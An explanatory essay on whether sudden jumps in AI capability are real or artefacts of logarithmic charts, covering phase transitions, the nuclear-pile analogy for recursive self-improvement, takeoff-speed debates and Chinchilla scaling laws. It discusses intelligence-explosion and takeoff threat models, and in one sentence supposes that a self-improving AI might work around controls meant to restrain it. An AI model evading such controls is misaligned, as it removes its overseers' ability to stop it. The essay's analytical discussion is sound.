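# Thresholds in AI capability scaling: which are real and which come from logarithmic scales

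## What counts as a genuine threshold?

Developers improve AI language models largely by training larger networks on more text with more computation. As scale grows, a model's average error in predicting text falls gradually, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether that suddenness is real. Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if small models lack them and large ones have them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued a year later that the sudden rise came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as still in dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, holds that the choice of metric explains part of many reported jumps and that some jumps reflect real transitions. There is also a broader argument about whether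 AI progress as a whole will reach something like the critical mass of a nuclear pile.

People on all sides use "threshold" to mean at least five different things, and much of their evidence comes from graphs with logarithmic axes. Both practices cause problems, but those caused by the axes are easier to deal with.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis (1, 2, 3, 4) and equal multiples on a logarithmic axis (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A semi-logarithmic plot has one axis of each kind, and a double-logarithmic plot has two logarithmic axes.

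An exponential grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If y starts at A and doubles every d years, then y = A × 2^(t/d), and taking logarithms gives log y = log A + (t/d) log 2. This is linear in t, so an exponential is a straight line on a semi-logarithmic plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, and the slope gives the doubling time. In a power law, y = a × x^b, multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. Its logarithm is log y = log a + b log x, which is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. A rising power law flattens out on a semi-logarithmic plot, and an exponential curves upward on a double-logarithmic one.

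AI companies often use a third arrangement, in which only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses the charts with which OpenAI introduced its o1 model, where test accuracy rises in a roughly straight line as compute grows. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the compute needed rises exponentially while progress looks steady. On a chart of ARC-AGI puzzle scores, the most expensive setting of the later o3 model used over a thousand times the compute of o1's cheapest, but appears only three ticks away. A logarithmic vertical axis has the reverse effect, making the growth of transistor counts on chips, from thousands to tens of billions, look like a modest slope.

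Logarithmic compute axes are legitimate for some questions. Wei defends them in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* because developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the first two would sit almost on top of each other on a linear axis. A logarithmic axis therefore suits somebody comparing generations of models, though a linear one is more useful to somebody paying for the compute.

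### Five things that share the name

In the strictest sense, a threshold is a jump in a function: a point where the function approaches one value as the input rises towards it and a different value as the input falls towards it. For example, z² = x has no real solutions when x is negative and two when x is positive, so the number of real solutions jumps at x = 0.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe phase transitions, such as water boiling, using two terms. An experimenter changes a control variable, such as temperature, and an order parameter, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron, responds. In a finite system, the response is never perfectly abrupt. Leo Kadanoff explains why in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009). The bulk properties of a finite system follow from a sum of finitely many exponentials,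 which is always smooth, so a true break needs an infinite sum. Kadanoff calls this the "extended singularity theorem" in *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011).

In a toy model of a system with N parts, let F(x) = (1/N) × log(1 + e^(N(x − c))), with the natural logarithm. This curve is smooth for every finite N. As N grows, it approaches a line that stays at zero up to a corner at x = c and then rises with slope 1. The slope of F rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve, and it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of about 4.4/N, which is 0.44 for ten parts and 0.0044 for a thousand. A glass of water has trillions of trillions of molecules, which is why its boiling looks perfectly sharp.

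Evidence for a phase transition therefore has to show the rise narrowing as the system grows, so a single steep curve is not enough. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) applies this test to neural networks by tracking accuracy as noise increases. The transition is continuous in finite networks and narrows as they gain units. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) warns against interpreting every S-curve in task performance as a physical transition. The test is harder to apply to scaling plots because model size is already the control variable on the horizontal axis. Researchers have to increase something else, such as problem length, to check whether the rise sharpens.

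A critical value of a feedback parameter is a different kind of threshold. Suppose each event causes k further events on average, as when each infected person infects k others. One case then leads to an average of k^n new cases in round n. For any fixed n, this number changes smoothly with k. After ten rounds, k = 0.99 gives 0.90 cases and k = 1.01 gives 1.10, but after a thousand rounds they give about 0.00004 and 21,000. The long-run outcome changes at k = 1, from dying out to growing without limit. The best-known example is a nuclear pile at critical mass.

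Other rises are steep but smooth at any size. Many molecular switches in cells follow the Hill equation, y = x^h / (1 + x^h), where y is the response as a share of its maximum, x is the input relative to the level that gives half the maximum, and h sets the steepness. With h = 1, the input has to grow 81-fold to take the response from 10% to 90% (Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen, 2013, *Ultrasensitive response motifs*). With h = 4, a threefold increase is enough. A cell can get h = 2 from a reaction that needs two signal molecules at once (Frank, 2013, *Input-output relations in biological systems*). Frank describes the response at high h as threshold-like, which is reasonable because the response stays near zero over a wider range of inputs. The input that produces 1% of the maximum rises from 0.01 at h = 1 to 0.56 at h = 8. But plotting the same data against x^h instead of x gives the gentle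 curve with h = 1.

The last kind of threshold is a line that people choose. A prominent example is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). This threshold has been in force since August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The same article requires the European Commission to amend the figure when technology makes that necessary. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls the figure an initial threshold and compute only one of the relevant approximations for capability.

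A lower threshold, which indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, rose tenfold during drafting without any change in the models. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP and the final guidelines set 10^23. The FLOP count is itself an estimate. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to calculate it, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters, each with its limitations. Two models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP fall on different sides of the 10^25 threshold for the legal presumption, but probably no test of their abilities could tell them apart.

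The point at which AI becomes cheaper than a human worker is also a threshold, although the AI cost curve has no special feature there. In the ARC-AGI results that Forethought examined, o3 at its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. If AI costs fall fourfold a year, the estimate Forethought used in January 2025, this thousandfold gap closes in about five years. If they fall tenfold a year, it closes in three. In either case, it closes sooner if the person charges $30. A buyer who always takes the cheaper option will switch all at once, which can matter a great deal to the worker, but buyers who face different wages and tasks will switch at different times.

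### A smooth curve that looks like a threshold

The Hill curve with h = 1 shows how much an axis can do. Let C be training compute, let C0 be some fixed amount of it, and suppose that a model's score on a test is

S = C / (C + C0).

On a linear compute axis, this curve is steepest at the start and keeps flattening as C grows, because its slope is C0/(C + C0)². A reader who saw that plot would call it diminishing returns and would not look for a threshold.

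Now put compute on a logarithmic axis. Writing u for the natural logarithm of C/C0, the same formula becomes S = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the standard S-curve, symmetrical about u = 0, which is the point C = C0. A developer who trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, gets these results:

| Compute | Score | Gain over previous model | Gain per C0 of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
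| 0.01 × C0 | 1% | – | – |
| 0.1 × C0 | 9% | 8 points | 90 points |
| C0 | 50% | 41 points | 45 points |
| 10 × C0 | 91% | 41 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 × C0 | 99% | 8 points | 0.09 points |

The third column seems to show an ability that is nearly absent, breaks through and then saturates. The fourth column, computed from the same five scores, falls at every step. Nothing happens inside the system at C0 except that the score passes one half. The point where the curve stops steepening also depends on how compute is plotted. Against the square root of compute, the curve is still an S, but that point moves to C0/3, where the score is 25%.

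Much the same thing happens when developers let a model try a problem repeatedly and keep the best answer. Forethought reproduces results of this kind from the paper *Large Language Monkeys*. When the number of tries is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the share of problems solved forms an S-curve that is fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. If a model solves a particular problem on 1% of independent tries, its chance of at least one success rises to about 10% with ten tries, 63% with a hundred and over 99.9% with a thousand. The model is the same throughout, so the S-curve cannot reflect a change in the model.

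### The knee of an exponential

Exponential growth on a linear plot seems slow at first and then suddenly fast. Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, called the turning point the knee of the curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects that exponentials have no knee, because changing the vertical scale moves the supposed knee to another date, and a logarithmic vertical axis turns the curve into a straight line.

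If a quantity doubles every year, its curve on a linear chart that ends at the latest data point reaches a tenth of its final height about 3.3 years before the end, because 2^3.3 is about 10. This is true whatever year the chart ends. A chart that ends in 2016 shows a take-off around 2013, while one that ends in 2026 shows a take-off around 2023 and looks flat around 2013. Kevin Kelly observed in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006) that anyone who plots an exponential up to the present will find the steep part at the present.

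Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, concedes the mathematics but argues that the same growth can matter more at a larger scale. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had exactly the same shape, but the consequences were far larger. That seems right, but the threshold then depends on facts about the world, such as how many people there are and what they can do with a network. Locating it requires evidence about those facts, which the shape of the growth curve cannot provide.

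Kurzweil also rejects one of Kelly's arguments, which extended a double-logarithmic chart of major events in history up to the present day. The horizontal axis of that chart measures time before the present: a million years, a thousand, ten, one. On such an axis the present lies infinitely far to the right, so no extension of the line ever arrives there, and Kurzweil is correct that the exercise is invalid. (Kelly also describes the double-logarithmic plot as the one that straightens an exponential. It is the semi-logarithmic plot that does so.)

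A logarithmic vertical axis removes the false knee, but it can also make a real jump easy to miss. Suppose a quantity jumps from 1,000 to 10,000 overnight. The jump fills 90% of a linear axis that runs from 0 to 10,000, but only a twelfth of a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to a trillion. With a little scatter in the data, a reader could mistake it for noise on the logarithmic axis, though a careful reader could still measure it.

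### The relabelling test

We can therefore test for a true jump by rescaling either axis with a continuous, strictly increasing function, which keeps the values in the same order and leaves no gaps. A true jump remains after any such rescaling. Suppose the output approaches a from below the critical point and a larger value b from above it. Rescaling the vertical axis by a function g changes these limits to g(a) and g(b), and g(b) is still larger than g(a). Rescaling the horizontal axis moves the jump to a different number but doesn't change the gap. Neither kind of rescaling can create a jump in a curve that had none.

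Knees, inflections and curvature depend on the choice of scale. Any continuous curve that always rises becomes a straight line on a suitable vertical scale, as an exponential does on a logarithmic one. A bend is therefore informative only if there is an independent reason to use the scales on which it appears. There is good reason to use calendar time and dollars, but it is much less clear whether any scale for "capability" can be justified in the same way.

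Corners, like the one in the toy phase transition, fall in between. A relabelling can remove a corner if it has its own corner in the right place, but not if it is smooth and its slope never reaches zero. The test for phase transitions therefore has to use only smooth relabellings of this kind, and it applies to the limit the curves approach as the system grows.

Pass/fail marking gives the same zero to a nearly right answer and a completely wrong one. It is therefore not strictly increasing, so it does not count as relabelling, and it can create a jump where the underlying quantity has none.

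Researchers have only a handful of models, and any finite set of points fits both a jump and a steep continuous rise. More models in between would help distinguish the two. On the curve C/(C + C0), two models a factor of ten apart in compute can differ by as much as 52 points. The largest possible gap falls to 17 points if each model has twice the compute of the one before, and to 2.4 points if each has 10% more. Across a true jump, the gap stops shrinking however fine the spacing. Wei accepts that improvement might look smooth if developers trained models at every size, but replies that they do not, and that a later rise still cannot be extrapolated from flat performance. That is a fair point about forecasting, but it leaves open whether the curve has a jump. Some of the flatness may also come from the test, because a model that would get 0.1% right over the long run will usually score zero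 on 100 questions.

The remaining case is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date T, as in y = 1/(T − t). If T is sixteen years away, y doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the sixteen years. A logarithmic vertical axis does not change this, since log y also grows without limit as t approaches T. Plotting −1/y gives a straight line, but the line reaches zero at T, and no finite positive value of y corresponds to zero or anything above it. The curve ends at T on every vertical scale. Only rescaling time can remove the finite end date. If time is measured as −log(T − t), y grows exponentially forever, but that scale has no value for T or any later moment.

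An exponential is finite at every date, and plotting it on a different vertical scale doesn't change that, as long as the scale gives every finite value a finite position. A quantity whose doubling time keeps shrinking doesn't necessarily become infinite at a finite date either. For example, 2^(t²) doubles faster and faster as t increases, but it is finite at every t.

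## What does the critical-mass analogy claim?

Turing (1950) compared minds to nuclear piles when answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Such a machine would respond to an idea and then stop, just as the disturbance from a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they received. A few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory, while animals were "very definitely subcritical". Turing left open whether anyone could build a supercritical machine, and described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

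Turing was counting ideas, and nothing in his analogy improves itself. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, introduced self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this repeated process recursive self-improvement.

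"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premise is that each machine can improve on the last, but it doesn't specify by how much. If the first redesign improves a machine's ability by 10% and each later one improves it by half the previous percentage, the machines keep getting better forever but never become more than about 21% better than the original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the first critical pile to the feedback loop of self-improving AI. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the pile to show that a very regular process can still produce an abrupt change, though he called the comparison with AI inexact. Yudkowsky (2013) retold the story in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a simple process to start from, and said in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy. He used the pile again in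 the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. The supplement's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably" and argues that smooth trends, such as the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, can still have wild results.

### How a pile goes critical

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some split more atoms, and others escape from the pile or are absorbed by other materials. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. Without neutrons from outside, one fission leads to an average of k^n fissions in generation n, the same pattern as the infections described earlier. On a logarithmic vertical axis, this average plots as a straight line with slope log k, which passes smoothly from negative to positive as k rises through 1. But whether the chain dies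 out or grows doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

Now suppose that an outside source adds S neutrons in every generation, and let N be the number of neutrons in the pile. The next generation then has kN + S. The level stops changing when N = kN + S, which gives

N = S / (1 − k).

Adding up the neutrons by generation gives the same result. The pile holds S neutrons added in the latest generation, kS descended from those added one generation earlier, k²S from those added two generations earlier, and so on. If the pile starts with no neutrons, the total after n generations is S × (1 − k^n)/(1 − k), which approaches S/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1.

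| k | Steady level | Generations needed to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × S | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 × S | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 × S | 2,301 |

At k = 1, the level rises by S in every generation, and above 1 it grows exponentially. A steady level therefore exists only when k is below 1, which makes k = 1 a real threshold.

The steady neutron level shows how close a pile is to this threshold. In the table, the level rises tenfold from each row to the next, even though all three piles are subcritical. Its reciprocal, (1 − k)/S, falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero at k = 1. An experimenter who knows how k depends on the controls can take a few readings, extend the line and estimate where the pile will go critical.

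But the readings take longer to settle as k approaches 1. After 100 generations, a pile with k = 0.999 has reached about 95 × S and one with k = 1.001 about 105 × S, a difference that a careless observer could miss. After 10,000 generations, they have reached about 1,000 × S and 22 million × S.

Enrico Fermi's team saw this pattern on 2 December 1942, when they started Chicago Pile-1, a heap of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. As *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts, Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium held the reaction down. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi ordered the last rod pulled about halfway out and correctly predicted where on the graph the neutron level would stop rising. The team pulled the rod out further, a foot or six inches at a time, and each time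 the level rose and flattened out again. At 11:30 an automatic safety rod shut the pile down while k was still below 1. People had chosen the rod's trigger point, which was unrelated to criticality. The team began again after lunch, and at 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold, until the team stopped the reaction.

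At that point k was 1.0006, so the reaction took about 1,160 generations to double. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons come from the later decay of fission products instead of directly from fission. The other 99.4%, the prompt neutrons, had a multiplication factor of only 0.9946, so the chain reaction would have died out without the delayed ones. The delayed neutrons lengthened the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so the pile took two minutes to double. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

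A pile has a further threshold at a total k of about 1.006, where the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Fermi's pile had gone about a tenth of the way from k = 1 to that point. Whether a reaction grows depends on k, but how fast it grows also depends on the generation time, so knowing only that k has passed 1 isn't enough to predict whether the next doubling will take minutes or a fraction of a second.

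### What would play the part of k?

The pile is a sound example of how a smooth change in an input can change the kind of outcome without any new mechanism. Fifty-seven layers of uranium behaved very differently from 56, even though the two heaps were nearly the same. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement notes that nobody makes a pile supercritical by creating "superneutrons".

For AI, however, there is no agreed definition of k, let alone a reason to think it must reach 1. A reader of the 2008 essay objected that Fermi had a precise model and could state its predictions beforehand, while Yudkowsky had not yet produced such a model. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this in the 2013 paper, where he treats the size of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem and sketches three scenarios.

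In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908 the first time and 6.915 the second, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as Yudkowsky suggests it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In the "intelligence explosion", the prompt k is well above 1. Here the AI can rewrite its own software or acquire more existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, so the factories correspond to the delayed neutrons.

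*Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, suggests measuring the strength of the feedback loop by how much the development of Intel's next generation of chips would slow down if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, or speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. Yudkowsky did not know the answer, but it is the right sort of question, because the fact that chip designers use computers doesn't tell us whether the loop is strong enough to matter. In the discussion of that post, Yudkowsky also agreed that most AIs would not take off, and gave self-optimising compilers (programs that speed up other programs, including themselves) as an example of a loop that stalls. The reply was that this leaves open which sorts of AI would take off.

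AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the more general sceptical argument that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. That seems a reasonable starting point, though a good measurement of this particular loop would override it.

Other differences could make an AI's growth either faster or slower than the analogy suggests. Fermi's team set k from outside with a rod, whereas an AI's k could fall as it uses up the easy improvements or rise as it gets better at finding them. The 2008 essay notes that the same fission can happen over and over, while each software improvement has to be new, so growth would be less regular than in a pile. Uranium doesn't try to push the control rod back out, as Yudkowsky remarks, but an AI might work around an obstacle.

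The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known opponent of the explosion scenario, and Yudkowsky attributes roughly the combustion view to him. The two argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008, and again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than those in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson's account, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson gave the result little weight, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. Criticality alone would not make the motion true. If thousands of firms exchanged ideas and the economy as a whole passed k = 1, growth could take off without any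 one firm getting far ahead.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written commentary on and discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky replies that an almost critical nuclear pile did come before the first critical one, "one hour earlier". Yudkowsky adds that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give hugely different output.

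This is true in the long run, but the gap between those two takes thousands of generations to develop. The hour was also short because Fermi's team pulled the rod out in steps of up to a foot. If they had moved it much more slowly, the pile would have stayed almost critical for much longer. The length of the warning depends on how quickly k rises, and we can't infer that rate for AI from the physics of uranium.

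Yudkowsky's point about measurement is stronger. Neutron counters registered the approach to criticality from the morning onwards, but early nuclear systems produced hardly any net power, so anyone judging them by their usefulness would have noticed nothing. World output may be a similarly poor measure of AI progress. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend almost until the end, partly because regulation and slow adoption keep new technology out of the economy. If so, Christiano's four-year doubling of world output might never happen, even if AI had been improving AI for some time. Measuring how much AI contributes to its own improvement would give an earlier warning.

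Yudkowsky's examples of abrupt progress in the same commentary include fission weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the jump in explosive power over the history of the technology from criticality, which is a change in the behaviour of a single pile. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 five million times. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions. The jump came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources on very different scales with nothing in between, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart to this in AI.

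Critical mass explains very little of the jump in explosive power that came with the first atomic bomb. Without it, weaker nuclear weapons might have come first, but Grace points out that scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over that period, each year would still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The power of the first atomic bomb is therefore no evidence that AI will advance abruptly.

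### From chimpanzees to humans

The pile shows only that thresholds of this kind are possible. Yudkowsky relies mainly on human evolution for evidence that intelligence has one. The supplement notes that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no special module for engineering. The human brain is three or four times larger and somewhat rewired. Our ancestors' brains changed step by step, yet the difference in what the two species can do is enormous. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky observes that chimpanzees take almost no part in the economy and don't outdo humans in any branch of science.

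Brain size alone can't explain the differences between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that most of them are "almost certainly algorithmic", because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if enlargement were enough. The paper concludes that there is "no calculable constant threshold" of computing power, since better algorithms keep changing how much the same hardware can do. The history of language models fits this. The supplement gives 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, or about five fourfold increases. Parameters aren't neurons, but a reader who expects something drastic from a single fourfold increase has to explain why it would be the next one and not one of those five.

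Yudkowsky's more careful argument is that extra thinking did not bring sharply diminishing returns while our ancestors' brains were growing. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better neural circuitry had let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking had brought them little benefit, natural selection would have shrunk the brain to save energy. It grew instead, which is evidence that better circuitry made additional tissue more worthwhile. This also shows how improvements in software and hardware can reinforce each other. Yudkowsky acknowledges that we can infer very little from this argument about how large the returns were.

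Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology, in an argument *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Richard Ngo, 2020) quotes at length. A chimpanzee's success depends on tasks that have little to do with science or engineering, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at science or engineering could go unused for millions of years. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. Christiano argues that progress is smooth in whatever a process selects for and can be very uneven in everything else. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects it to improve smoothly.

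AI Impacts agrees, and adds that human success may owe more to groups than to individuals. Language lets people accumulate discoveries, and a person who had to start from nothing would look far less impressive beside a chimpanzee. AI Impacts also questions the idea that adding hardware will suddenly produce a large jump in capability. If more computing power brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes an exception, in which a group with a working AI design tries running it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. That requires a very large and easy gain that nobody has yet taken, which is possible just after a new discovery but less likely where companies compete to scale up.

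Hanson doubts that there was one decisive change at all. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that the research on human uniqueness traces language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, and that most innovation consists of many small steps with an occasional larger one. People with high ability at one mental task tend to have it at others, which might suggest a single powerful mechanism, but Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) offers other explanations, such as general brain chemistry or abilities that support one another. Important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would shift Hanson's view. (Hanson also put human-level AI at least a century away in 2019. That looks far too slow now, but slow progress and smooth progress are separate claims.)

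Several small improvements can still produce a large gap. The 2008 essay describes human evolution as a cascade, in which better modelling of other minds may have led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. Yudkowsky admits that the sequence is a guess and that the sample size is one.

In the 2021 commentary, Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with a fairly small number of genetic changes, so designs with very different abilities must lie close together. That seems right, but AI developers may still pass through useful designs in between, because they search differently and can stop to exploit whatever they find.

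Ngo looks for a middle position by asking why other animals lack culture. One possibility is that culture isn't much use until a species has other skills. If an animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time and passes it to one other animal, the skill lasts for an average of ten holders, and at 95% it lasts for twenty. This is the formula 1/(1 − k) again, with copying accuracy as k. A small gain in accuracy then makes culture much more valuable, whatever evolution is selecting for. But with only one learner per teacher, k can't exceed 1, so greater accuracy only makes the chain longer. If each holder teaches two others, k is twice the accuracy and passes 1 once accuracy is above 50%. A commenter on Ngo's post notes that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish would pass k = 1 before building a house would, so the total stock of culture could grow gradually even if each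 skill spread abruptly.

Ngo gives 40% to this explanation, 45% to Christiano's view that evolution wasn't selecting for culture, and 15% to the possibility that culture was too complex for other species to acquire. These are very rough guesses, and the post moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Both sides accept a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Rohin Shah, defending Christiano in the same discussion, expects progress would be much smoother than it was for our ancestors, while Ngo leans slightly the other way. AI development resembles the breeding programme more than it resembles natural selection, which favours Christiano's view. But Ngo cautions that developers can select only for what they notice and can measure. They neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour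 Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*, and they often train on whichever tasks are easiest to score. An ability that those tasks don't reward could lag for a long time, then improve quickly once somebody works out how to train it.

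## Do scaling laws contain thresholds?

Developers measure the average prediction error, or loss, for language models of every size. If models pass through a critical point as they grow, these measurements are a good place to look for it. Researchers summarise the measurements in scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of many training runs.

### The loss formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this law:

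L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties together are the reducible loss.

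People call this the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model from the same project. Its original constants are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

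| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The published constants implied that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected constants give about 20, but the corrected B has a standard error of 1,293, so its exact value is very uncertain.

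Researchers still widely use this fitting method, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting parameters, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) got different constants from the same data depending on whether the fit used the loss or its logarithm. Developers also have a reason to depart from 20 tokens per parameter. The usual laws ignore the cost of running a model after training, as Shu, Jia and colleagues point out in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026). Counting that cost favours a smaller model trained on more text.

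Training compute is usually approximated as 6 × N × D FLOP. With a budget of C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)), so both penalties shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this is C^(−0.154), so ten times the compute reduces the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is 0.70. The corrected exponents give a fall of about 34%. The compute exponent also varies between experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 on small models with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, which gives a fall of 19%.

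The corrected formula gives these values when the developer always chooses the best mix of parameters and text:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss | Fall in loss | Fall per extra 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.306 | 0.488 | – | – |
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 0.324 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 0.215 | 0.109 | 0.0012 |
| 10^24 | 1.960 | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.00008 |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.000005 |

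The reducible loss falls by the same percentage at every step, so it forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The last column shrinks about fifteenfold at every step. On linear axes, the first four rows would lie in the leftmost tenth of the plot, where the curve drops steeply, and the rest of the curve would look almost flat.

Neither plot contains a threshold, because a power law has no special scale. However, the last three rows lie beyond the original training runs, so the law could fail there. The law also describes only the loss, so particular abilities might still appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

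### Steady progress or terrible returns?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the straight lines have misled people. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which sets out Ord's argument, points out that halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore took a million times the compute. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord remarks that in any other area of life we would hope to notice an improvement after spending 70 times as much. He calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

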